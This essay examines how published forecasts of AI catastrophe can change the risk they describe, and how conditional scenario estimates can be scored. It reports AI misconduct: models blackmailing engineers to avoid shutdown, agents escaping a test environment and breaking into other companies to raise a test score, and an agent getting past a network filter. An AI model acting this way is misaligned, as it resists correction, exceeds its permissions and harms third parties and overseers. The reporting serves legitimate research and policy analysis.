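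By the same measure, an inaccurate panel scores better in the AI example. If the panel always published exactly 10%, governments would always impose limits and the risk would be 2%. The average squared error would be about 0.026, compared with about 0.089 for the coin toss. The panel would overstate the risk every time, but the world would be safer. Some people might see that as a good reason to exaggerate. Others would say that governments should decide on limits after reading honest figures, which the conditional pair gives them.

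| What the panel publishes (all figures invented) | What governments do | Actual risk | Whether the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nothing | 20% | No |
| 10% | Impose limits | 2% | No |
| 20% | Impose limits | 2% | No |
| Just under or just over 10%, at random | Impose limits 56% of the time | 20% or 2%, about 10% on average | Only on average |
| 20% without limits, 2% with them | Impose limits | 2% | Yes |

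A forecaster who doesn't know R can still learn how to randomise, by the following method. She publishes a forecast, sees what happens, adjusts her forecasting rule and repeats this n times. After that, whenever she needs a forecast, she picks one of her n past rules at random and uses it. Perdomo shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining error is no more than:

Regret(n)/n + 4 × √((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

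C is the set of tests the forecasts must pass, and |C| is the number of tests. Regret(n) is the most total error her method can accumulate on any one test over n rounds. It grows more slowly than n, so both terms shrink as n grows. For the methods Perdomo considers, the error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The simplest test checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. For one of Perdomo's methods, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the two averages differ by at most five percentage points after about 25,000 rounds. A hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients could collect that much data. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a forecaster might need far fewer rounds in practice. After one round, the formula allows an error of up to 792 percentage points, which rules nothing out because the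 error can't exceed 100.

An existential catastrophe allows at most one round of forecasting, and nobody would be left to revise the forecast afterwards. A panel could practise on more frequent events, such as serious security breaches at AI companies, but governments may react very differently to a forecast of extinction than to a forecast of breaches. Perdomo also assumes that people react to a given forecast the same way in every round, but governments would probably pay less attention to a warning if the events predicted in several earlier ones hadn't happened.

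### Whether warnings about AI cause restraint or a race

In the examples so far, a higher published risk makes people more careful, but a warning about AI could also make them less careful. After reading a report that AI will soon be powerful enough to disempower humanity, one government may conclude that nobody should build such AI, and another that it must do so before its rivals. The second government would be reacting as Merton's two nations did.

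Suppose, with invented figures, that alarming estimates cause a race. The risk is 5% if the published figure is 10% or lower and 25% if it is 20% or higher, and it rises steadily in between. Both 5% and 25% are then fixed points. If the author publishes 5%, governments stay calm and she is right. If she publishes 25%, they race and she is right again. (15% is a fixed point too, but an unstable one. If she published 16%, the risk would be 17%, and each revision would move her closer to 25%.)

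Her evidence about AI doesn't determine which of these figures she should publish, because each would be correct once published. Most people would want her to choose 5%, but that choice depends on a judgment about which future is better. She can avoid making that judgment by publishing conditional figures: 5% if governments don't race and 25% if they do.

Whether a forecast of people's behavior comes true depends on how each person responds to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who act as they expect most others to act, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. When everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can make itself true, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed. When there are many hermits, a forecast tends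 to make itself false. Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public forecast is still possible in that case, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe her, because people correct their expectations after each mistake, which again requires several rounds.

AI companies could be trackers or hermits. A tracker would slow down if its rivals did, so a credible forecast of an industry slowdown could help bring one about. The same forecast would encourage a hermit to race, because it would speed up to exploit its rivals' delay.

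Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a third possibility in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. A forecast about whether rivals will slow down would then have no effect on a company's decision. Only a change in the incentives, such as a treaty with penalties, would help. So an author has to know which of these games companies are playing to predict how they will respond to her report, and the companies may not know themselves.

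### Texts that help to train the systems they describe

A warning about AI can also affect the risk without persuading any human. Developers train language models on text that includes fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. A model that learns from such text how AI systems behave might behave the same way.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, which was about 9% of the original data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each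 model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the harmful one, such as secretly training its successor to share its own goals.

| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
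| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference between 45% and 31% is the best evidence here that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed fiction, news and ordinary discussion along with serious warnings, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A published probability of catastrophe would be a tiny part of what the filter removed.

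The experiment gives researchers little reason to stop publishing warnings. Adding good examples reduced harmful choices far more than removing discussion of AI did. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they discuss the danger openly. Adding bad examples had a small effect in scenarios like those in the documents and none in the others.

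Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, the stage that teaches a model to act as a helpful assistant. Afterwards, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour chose harmful actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, the harm could last.

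These were weak models by 2026 standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many hours with access to real computers. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They cite evidence that the influence of early training grows with a model's size. But Anthropic's *persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like the characters they learned from text.

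Anthropic found something similar in its own models. In tests from 2025, engineers in a fictional company planned to shut an AI system down, and some models blackmailed them to prevent it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the models "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect this kind of behaviour. They trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of tests, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this evaluation.

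The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) makes the link between such stories and blackmail sound more certain than the research does. Kutasov and colleagues showed that stories about AI behaving well reduce blackmail, but they didn't remove the stories about evil AI to see whether the blackmail would stop. They also blame a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely showed a model how to behave when it could use tools. On that account, the stories mattered because the company had not yet taught its models better behavior. Developers can therefore do much to control this form of reflexivity, whatever other people write about AI.

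### "Pacing the Frontier" and the pauses of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the employees urge the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the time thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

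News reports differed on what this meant. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents the letter as a request to slow AI development so that safety measures can catch up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a request for help building tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The quoted sentence fits Nolan's reading better, because in it the signers ask for the ability to slow down, much like the "off switch" that Barnett and Scher propose. Someone who hopes never to use that ability could still sign the letter.

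The letter relies on a forecast. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. If the letter leads governments to restrain AI, that forecast will have helped change the future it describes.

But on 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI had also revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios, they broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. He later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

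Altman's explanation suggests that the incident caused the pause, and he is better placed than most people to know. But he had been hearing warnings for years about AI systems escaping human control. Without them, he might have treated the breach as an ordinary security failure, fixed the test environment and continued training. His later remark is also partly a forecast, since it concerns capabilities that society will have to harden against.

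On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, which is how a tracker would behave, at least on this one measure. But the essay appeared more than seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it also can't show what an argument achieves without an incident.

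Reporters disagreed about which incident led OpenAI to pause work again on its most capable models in September. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press tied it to agents that probed US government websites during the summer.

Better records of what executives were thinking would not fully solve the problem, because warnings and incidents can strengthen each other. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of pausing with neither a warning nor an incident, 10% with only a warning, 15% with only an incident and 60% with both (invented figures). The incident raises the chance of a pause by 50 points if there has also been a warning, and the warning raises it by 45 points if there has also been an incident. Together they raise it by only 55 points, so the two contributions can't be added up. Someone who says the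 incident caused the pause and someone who says the warning did can both be right, in the sense that the pause would probably not have happened if either had been missing.

Warnings and pauses can also have a common cause. If AI systems become more dangerous, researchers will write more warnings and companies will have more reason to pause, even if nobody in charge reads the warnings. This is the same bias that makes regulated worlds look more dangerous than unregulated ones. Measuring the effect of a warning would require comparing companies that received it with similar companies that didn't, but every large AI company knew about both the breach and the letter.

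The events of 2026 therefore show that AI companies can change course within weeks when they are alarmed, but they aren't enough to estimate the slope of R or how far the risk fell. A company that pauses training for two weeks and then continues as before may have reduced the risk very little.

### How much published figures change behaviour

Researchers have studied this question in elections, where polls tell voters what other voters intend to do. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes how polls can become self-fulfilling through the bandwagon effect, in which people change their opinions to match the majority. Simon's 1954 paper also considered the underdog effect, in which voters move towards the candidate who is behind.

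These effects can cancel out. Suppose a poll makes 3% of voters switch to the leading candidate and another 3% switch to the one behind. The result doesn't change, even though the poll changed the votes of 6% of voters. An average effect close to zero is therefore weak evidence that people ignore published figures. The same could happen with a warning about AI if it made one government cautious and another more eager to race.

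Polls are a limited guide to how publishing an estimate of AI catastrophe might change the risk. A poll measures support for each side, not a probability. Voters can also respond to a poll individually within days, whereas a government responding to a warning has to pass laws and perhaps negotiate with rivals. The experiments on language models are better controlled, and in some of them documents about well-behaved AI reduced harmful choices by more than 30 percentage points. But they measured how thousands or millions of documents affected models, not how a single probability affects people.

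There seems to be no comparable measurement for published probabilities of AI catastrophe. A panel could start by randomly assigning officials to read an overall estimate, a pair of conditional estimates or neither, and then asking which limits they would support. If officials who read "20% without limits, 2% with them" supported limits more often than those who read "10%", the panel would know that the form of the estimate affects support. It still wouldn't know what those officials would do under pressure from industry, or how other governments would respond to them. But even a rough result would be better than the assumption behind most published estimates, that nobody reacts at all.

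### What is still reflexive in a conditional figure

A conditional figure doesn't become wrong just because publishing it changes which scenario happens. That change is usually the largest effect of publication, and it can make scenario weights outdated as soon as governments read them. Epidemic projections can become outdated in the same way when they frighten people into staying at home. But publication can also change what people do within a scenario, and that can make a conditional figure wrong.

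The scenario "without limits" leaves developers free to decide how careful to be. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk in that scenario is 20% if nobody publishes an estimate, and that each published percentage point prompts enough voluntary caution to lower the risk by a tenth of a point. The fixed point, where the published estimate matches the resulting risk, is 0.20/1.1, or 18.2%. An author who publishes 20% will be wrong by two points, since the risk will be 18%. In the earlier example, publishing 20% as an overall estimate led to an error of ten points. Conditioning on the scenario reduces the error by ruling out a reaction from governments, but some error remains because developers can still react.

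The figure for the scenario with limits can change in the opposite direction. If officials read that limits reduce the risk to 2%, they may decide the problem is solved and cut the budget for inspections. Developers who read the same report may expect limits soon and hurry to release their systems before they start. Either reaction could raise the risk with limits above 2%. The author can address some of this by specifying in the scenario the inspection budget and how long after their announcement the limits start.

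The reaction within a scenario could also be sudden. If a company had promised to stop training whenever an official panel put the risk without government limits at 15% or more, that conditional figure would have the same problem as the overall figure in the earlier example. The panel would have to give two estimates for the scenario, one if the company stops and another if it continues.

Climate projections mostly avoid this difficulty because they fix emissions, and the atmosphere doesn't respond to what the IPCC publishes. An AI assessment can't assume that its subject is unaffected by what it publishes, even for facts that no government chooses. If Tice and colleagues are right, an AI system's behavior depends partly on what people have written about AI, and a widely copied report about catastrophe could end up in the training data of the systems it describes. The effect of one report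 is probably very small, and developers can counteract it by adding better examples or improving post-training. An author worried about this effect can include in her scenarios what developers do about training data, just as she would include inspections.

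## Checking conditional statements against what happened

An assessor who estimates the risk of catastrophe separately for a race, voluntary safeguards and enforced limits will see at most one of these pathways happen. If countries impose limits, nobody will learn what a race would have led to. Events probably won't match any of her descriptions exactly either, so she can always blame a bad estimate on the mismatch. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have the same problem, and have found ways to test at least part of a conditional statement.

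### Correcting past climate projections

In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues projected global warming under three scenarios. Their projection for Scenario B, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%. The model might have overstated how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or the scenario might have assumed more of these gases than there turned out to be.

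Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), found a way to tell these errors apart. They took 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 and first compared the projected temperatures with the observed ones. Ten agreed within the uncertainties. They then compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of radiative forcing:

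1. Take the changes in temperature and forcing that the model projected, from its publication until 2017 or the end of the model run.
2. Fit a line to find the warming per watt per square metre.
3. Multiply by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of CO2, to get the warming per doubling.
4. Repeat the calculation for the real world, using five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of the actual forcing.
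5. Count the projection as consistent if the 95% range for the difference between the two results includes zero.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are:

Implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

This check doesn't require rerunning the models, some of which are half a century old. In Hansen's Scenario B, temperatures rose about 54% faster than in reality, and forcing rose about 27% faster. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model produced roughly 21% too much warming for each unit of forcing. Some of that excess comes from comparing the model's air temperatures with records that use water temperatures at sea, which makes the models' trends look about 7% too high. The rest is within the uncertainty, so Scenario B passes the check.

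After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed now passed, two still failed, and one that had passed, a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell, now failed. Like several others from that decade, it ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which exaggerated the warming, and left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which reduced it. The two errors roughly cancelled, so its projected temperature had matched observations before the correction.

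Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no warming. The correction raised some models' scores and lowered others', so it does more than excuse bad forecasts. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

The method has limits. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing stops rising after 2000 but the ocean is still warming in response to earlier forcing, so the ratio of warming to forcing is misleading. The 17 projections also aren't independent, since three come from Hansen's 1988 model. The researchers left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data were too few to judge it. The IPCC has since repeated the comparison with newer temperature data.

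The main advantage of this test is that it applies to pathways that didn't happen. A model that gives the right warming per unit of forcing on the actual pathway will probably do so on a somewhat different one, because the physics is the same. Finding that an estimate of AI risk under voluntary safeguards was accurate would be much weaker evidence about the risk in a race, because companies might behave quite differently.

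### Scoring epidemic scenarios

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public responded. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, and critics later cited the projection as a failed forecast. But the projection assumed no response, so unlike a forecast of the actual death toll, it didn't have to remain correct after people reacted to it.

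This defence also means that the number of deaths under a lockdown can't be evidence for the projection of 510,000 deaths. But people can test a model's inputs. Suppose a model uses a death rate of 1% among infected people, and blood tests later show that the true rate is 0.5% (invented figures). Its projection of deaths in an unchecked epidemic was then about twice as high as it should have been, even though no such epidemic occurred.

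The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from several research teams, allowed a more direct test. It published 14 rounds of projections from February 2021 to November 2022. Most rounds had four scenarios, combining two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less infectious variant. Before scoring any projections, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues decided which scenarios had come close to reality (*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, 2023).

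The researchers first discarded every week after a variant unanticipated by the scenarios had become dominant in the United States, which removed 79 of 400 projected weeks. On average, such variants arrived 22 weeks into a projection. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenario closest to what had happened with vaccination and variants, or kept two if the data couldn't separate them. This left 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week.

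Even in these favourable cases, the projections' 95% ranges were too narrow. The combined projection's ranges contained the actual number of cases, hospital admissions or deaths only about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. But the combined projection's errors were 39–58% smaller than those from assuming that numbers would stay the same.

The scenarios closest to reality produced the most accurate projections in 24 of 42 comparisons. If the method worked perfectly, they would have done so in all 42. In the other 18, projections with less realistic assumptions did at least as well, so some of the accuracy was luck. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the scenarios afterwards gives scenario projections an unfair advantage over ordinary forecasts, which allow only one attempt. They suggest rerunning the models with the conditions that occurred,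 which would avoid the need to choose a closest scenario.

The projections for the Delta variant were the worst. The scenarios correctly bracketed how infectious Delta was, but the models missed the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast, and people probably changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. A scenario's assumptions can hold and its projection can still be wrong because of something the scenario left out.

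Human behaviour was also the hardest part of the scenarios to check. The 14 rounds had 28 main assumptions, and the researchers could compare 19 of them with data. They found no adequate record of how well people had complied with measures such as distancing, so they treated the scenarios that differed on this as equally realistic. In an AI scenario, the most important condition may be how well companies comply with a rule.

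### What happens when a question is voided

Forecasting sites usually void a conditional question if its condition isn't met, so nobody receives a score and anyone who bet gets a refund. This is fair to forecasters but gives them little reason to think carefully about unlikely conditions.

Suppose a forecaster estimates how likely an AI disaster is if the United States and China sign a treaty, which has a 5% chance of being signed (all figures here are invented). She answers 30%, though an afternoon's research would have led her to 10%. If her score is penalised by the squared error, skipping the research adds 0.2², or 0.04, to her expected penalty when the treaty is signed. Because the treaty is so unlikely, it adds only 0.002 to her expected penalty overall.

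The site could instead ask for the chance that countries sign the treaty and a disaster follows. It would never have to void that question, but the incentive would be weaker. Her mistake would change her answer by only one percentage point, from 1.5% to 0.5%, for an expected penalty of 0.0001. The site could restore the original incentive by paying twenty times as much for questions whose condition has a 5% chance of being met, provided the forecasters trust it to pay.

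Voiding also leaves very little evidence. If a site asks 100 conditional questions and each condition has a 10% chance of being met, about ten will count. Someone who gave each of those ten a 5% chance of disaster would expect no disasters 60% of the time, while someone who gave each a 1% chance would expect none 90% of the time. A record with no disasters would therefore barely distinguish the two forecasters, even though one thinks the risk is five times as high.

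The questions that get scored aren't a random sample either. Governments sign treaties when they are alarmed or trust each other, so a forecaster could have an excellent record on signed treaties and still be wrong about what a treaty would do under other conditions. If a site asks about the risk both with and without a treaty, it must void one of the two questions. It can therefore never score the difference between the two forecasts, which is what a government deciding whether to sign most needs to know.

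### Linking near-term events to long-run risk

Another approach is to ask which events in the next few years would change people's forecasts for the distant future. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000, and which earlier events would change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with definite criteria. A conditional tree links such events to the final outcome, with a probability for each branch.

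Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then judged a selection of the questions. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at about 17%. The table shows how likely each group thought five events were by 2030, and how many times higher its estimate of extinction risk would be if each one happened.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters: chance | Risk multiplied by | Experts: chance | Risk multiplied by |
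|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, housing or work | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
| Developers or experts find that a leading AI system behaved deceptively, after a costly incident | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Experts say extinction-level pathogens will soon be practical and fairly cheap to make | 39% | 1.9 | 25% | 0.8 |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, doubles every two years | 33% | 2.5 | 17% | 1.2 |
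| AI systems buy more than $1 million of goods or services a year by themselves | 35% | 1.0 | 54% | 1.6 |

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer should reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction. A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the person's estimate a lot. For superforecasters, the questions for 2030 from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites.

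The first event in the table scored highest with both groups, but learning whether it happened would remove only 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 1.3% of the experts'. One superforecaster, who thought the event would raise the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, accounts for almost all of that group's multiplier of 13. On average, the other seven wouldn't have changed their estimates. The experts expected to learn far more from questions about 2040–2070 than from those about 2030.

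Forecasters who use trees at least commit themselves to revising their estimates as events unfold. The superforecaster with the hundredfold multiplier gave the event a 0.5% chance, which accounts for 0.05 percentage points of her 0.1% estimate. If 2030 passes without it, she must lower her estimate to about 0.05% to be consistent. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether forecasters revise their views as they said they would. This would show whether the forecasters are consistent, but not whether 0.05% is the right figure.

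The answers will also help compare the two groups' forecasts. The experts thought a costly deception incident was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, so an incident would favor the experts' view of AI by about two to one. It would be much weaker evidence for their view of extinction, because they could be right about deceptive systems but wrong about whether those systems lead to extinction. Both groups are too small to represent experts or forecasters in general.

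*Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus, lets anyone try the same exercise. It pairs the extinction question with four of the indicators and ends on 1 July 2100.

### What could be checked by 2030

Sarma and colleagues note that no one's accuracy in forecasting human-level AI can be judged yet, because no such forecasts have resolved. They recommend systematically comparing influential models with what happens. Some published estimates can be checked this way within a few years, though mostly only in part.

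The Delphi estimates of AI risk end in late 2030, and anyone can download the data. Their weak point is the condition, because people may be unable to agree in 2030 whether the world followed business as usual, pragmatic mitigations or neither. This is hard to judge now that OpenAI has paused training and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause.

Forecasts of lower levels of harm would be easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, because more of these harms will occur. The experts also gave probabilities for "substantial" harm, such as 1–99 casualties, and "severe" harm, such as up to a million deaths. Comparing these probabilities with recorded incidents would show whether the experts tend to exaggerate, although someone who is accurate about small accidents may still be wrong about large ones. The scale could also cause disputes. As Saeri and colleagues describe it, severe financial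 losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither category.

For rare disasters, checking a conditional forecast against what happened can be almost useless, even if the condition holds. Biosecurity experts put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a test, which it has since done. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is therefore 99.7% under the first estimate and 98.5% under the second, so a year without one would barely help show which estimate was better.

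Authors who want people to check their scenarios should state when the condition must begin, how long it must last and when the outcome period ends. They should also use observable thresholds. The AI Futures Project defines its "automated coder" by a choice between a company's programmers and its AI, which no company is likely to face. A forecast of the automated coder's arrival therefore needs a substitute measure, such as the share of software projects that AI completes without help. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar indicators for deciding when to revise plans, including AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

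Measured inputs matter most, because without them nobody can correct a projection the way climate scientists do. Suppose an assessor projects 40 serious AI incidents by 2030 if companies release 20 systems without outside testing, or two per system. Companies release only ten such systems, and 24 incidents follow (all figures invented). That is 2.4 incidents per system, so she underestimated how dangerous each one was. Someone who didn't know how many systems were released would think she had overestimated the danger by two-thirds.

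That calculation assumes that incidents rise in proportion to untested releases and that companies report them equally well throughout. Both assumptions are less certain than the relationship between forcing and temperature. The calculation also requires someone to keep collecting the data. One of the main sources of US COVID-19 data stopped in March 2023, before the period covered by the last rounds of projections had ended, and AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years. A scenario should therefore name who will measure each input and who will replace them if they stop.

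### Where checking stops

Forecasts of extinction can't be checked in this way, because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. A question about extinction is in effect voided if the answer is yes, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should report 0%, whatever she believes.

Human survival to 2100 wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because the superforecasters gave it a 99.75% chance and the experts about 83%. It would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.2 to one. Extinction would favour the experts far more strongly, but no one would be alive to learn from it.

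*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments. An organiser can then reward them now instead of waiting until 2100. This gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If they all share a mistaken assumption, those who best predict the resulting judgments will score highest.

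Checking can still improve the earlier parts of an estimate. Carlsmith's first four premises cover whether people build and release systems that seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. His probabilities for them multiply to about 13.5%, and people could observe whether those events happen by 2070. The other two premises are that humanity permanently loses power and that this is an existential catastrophe. Their combined probability given the first four is about 38%, and nobody could correct that figure from experience in time to use it.
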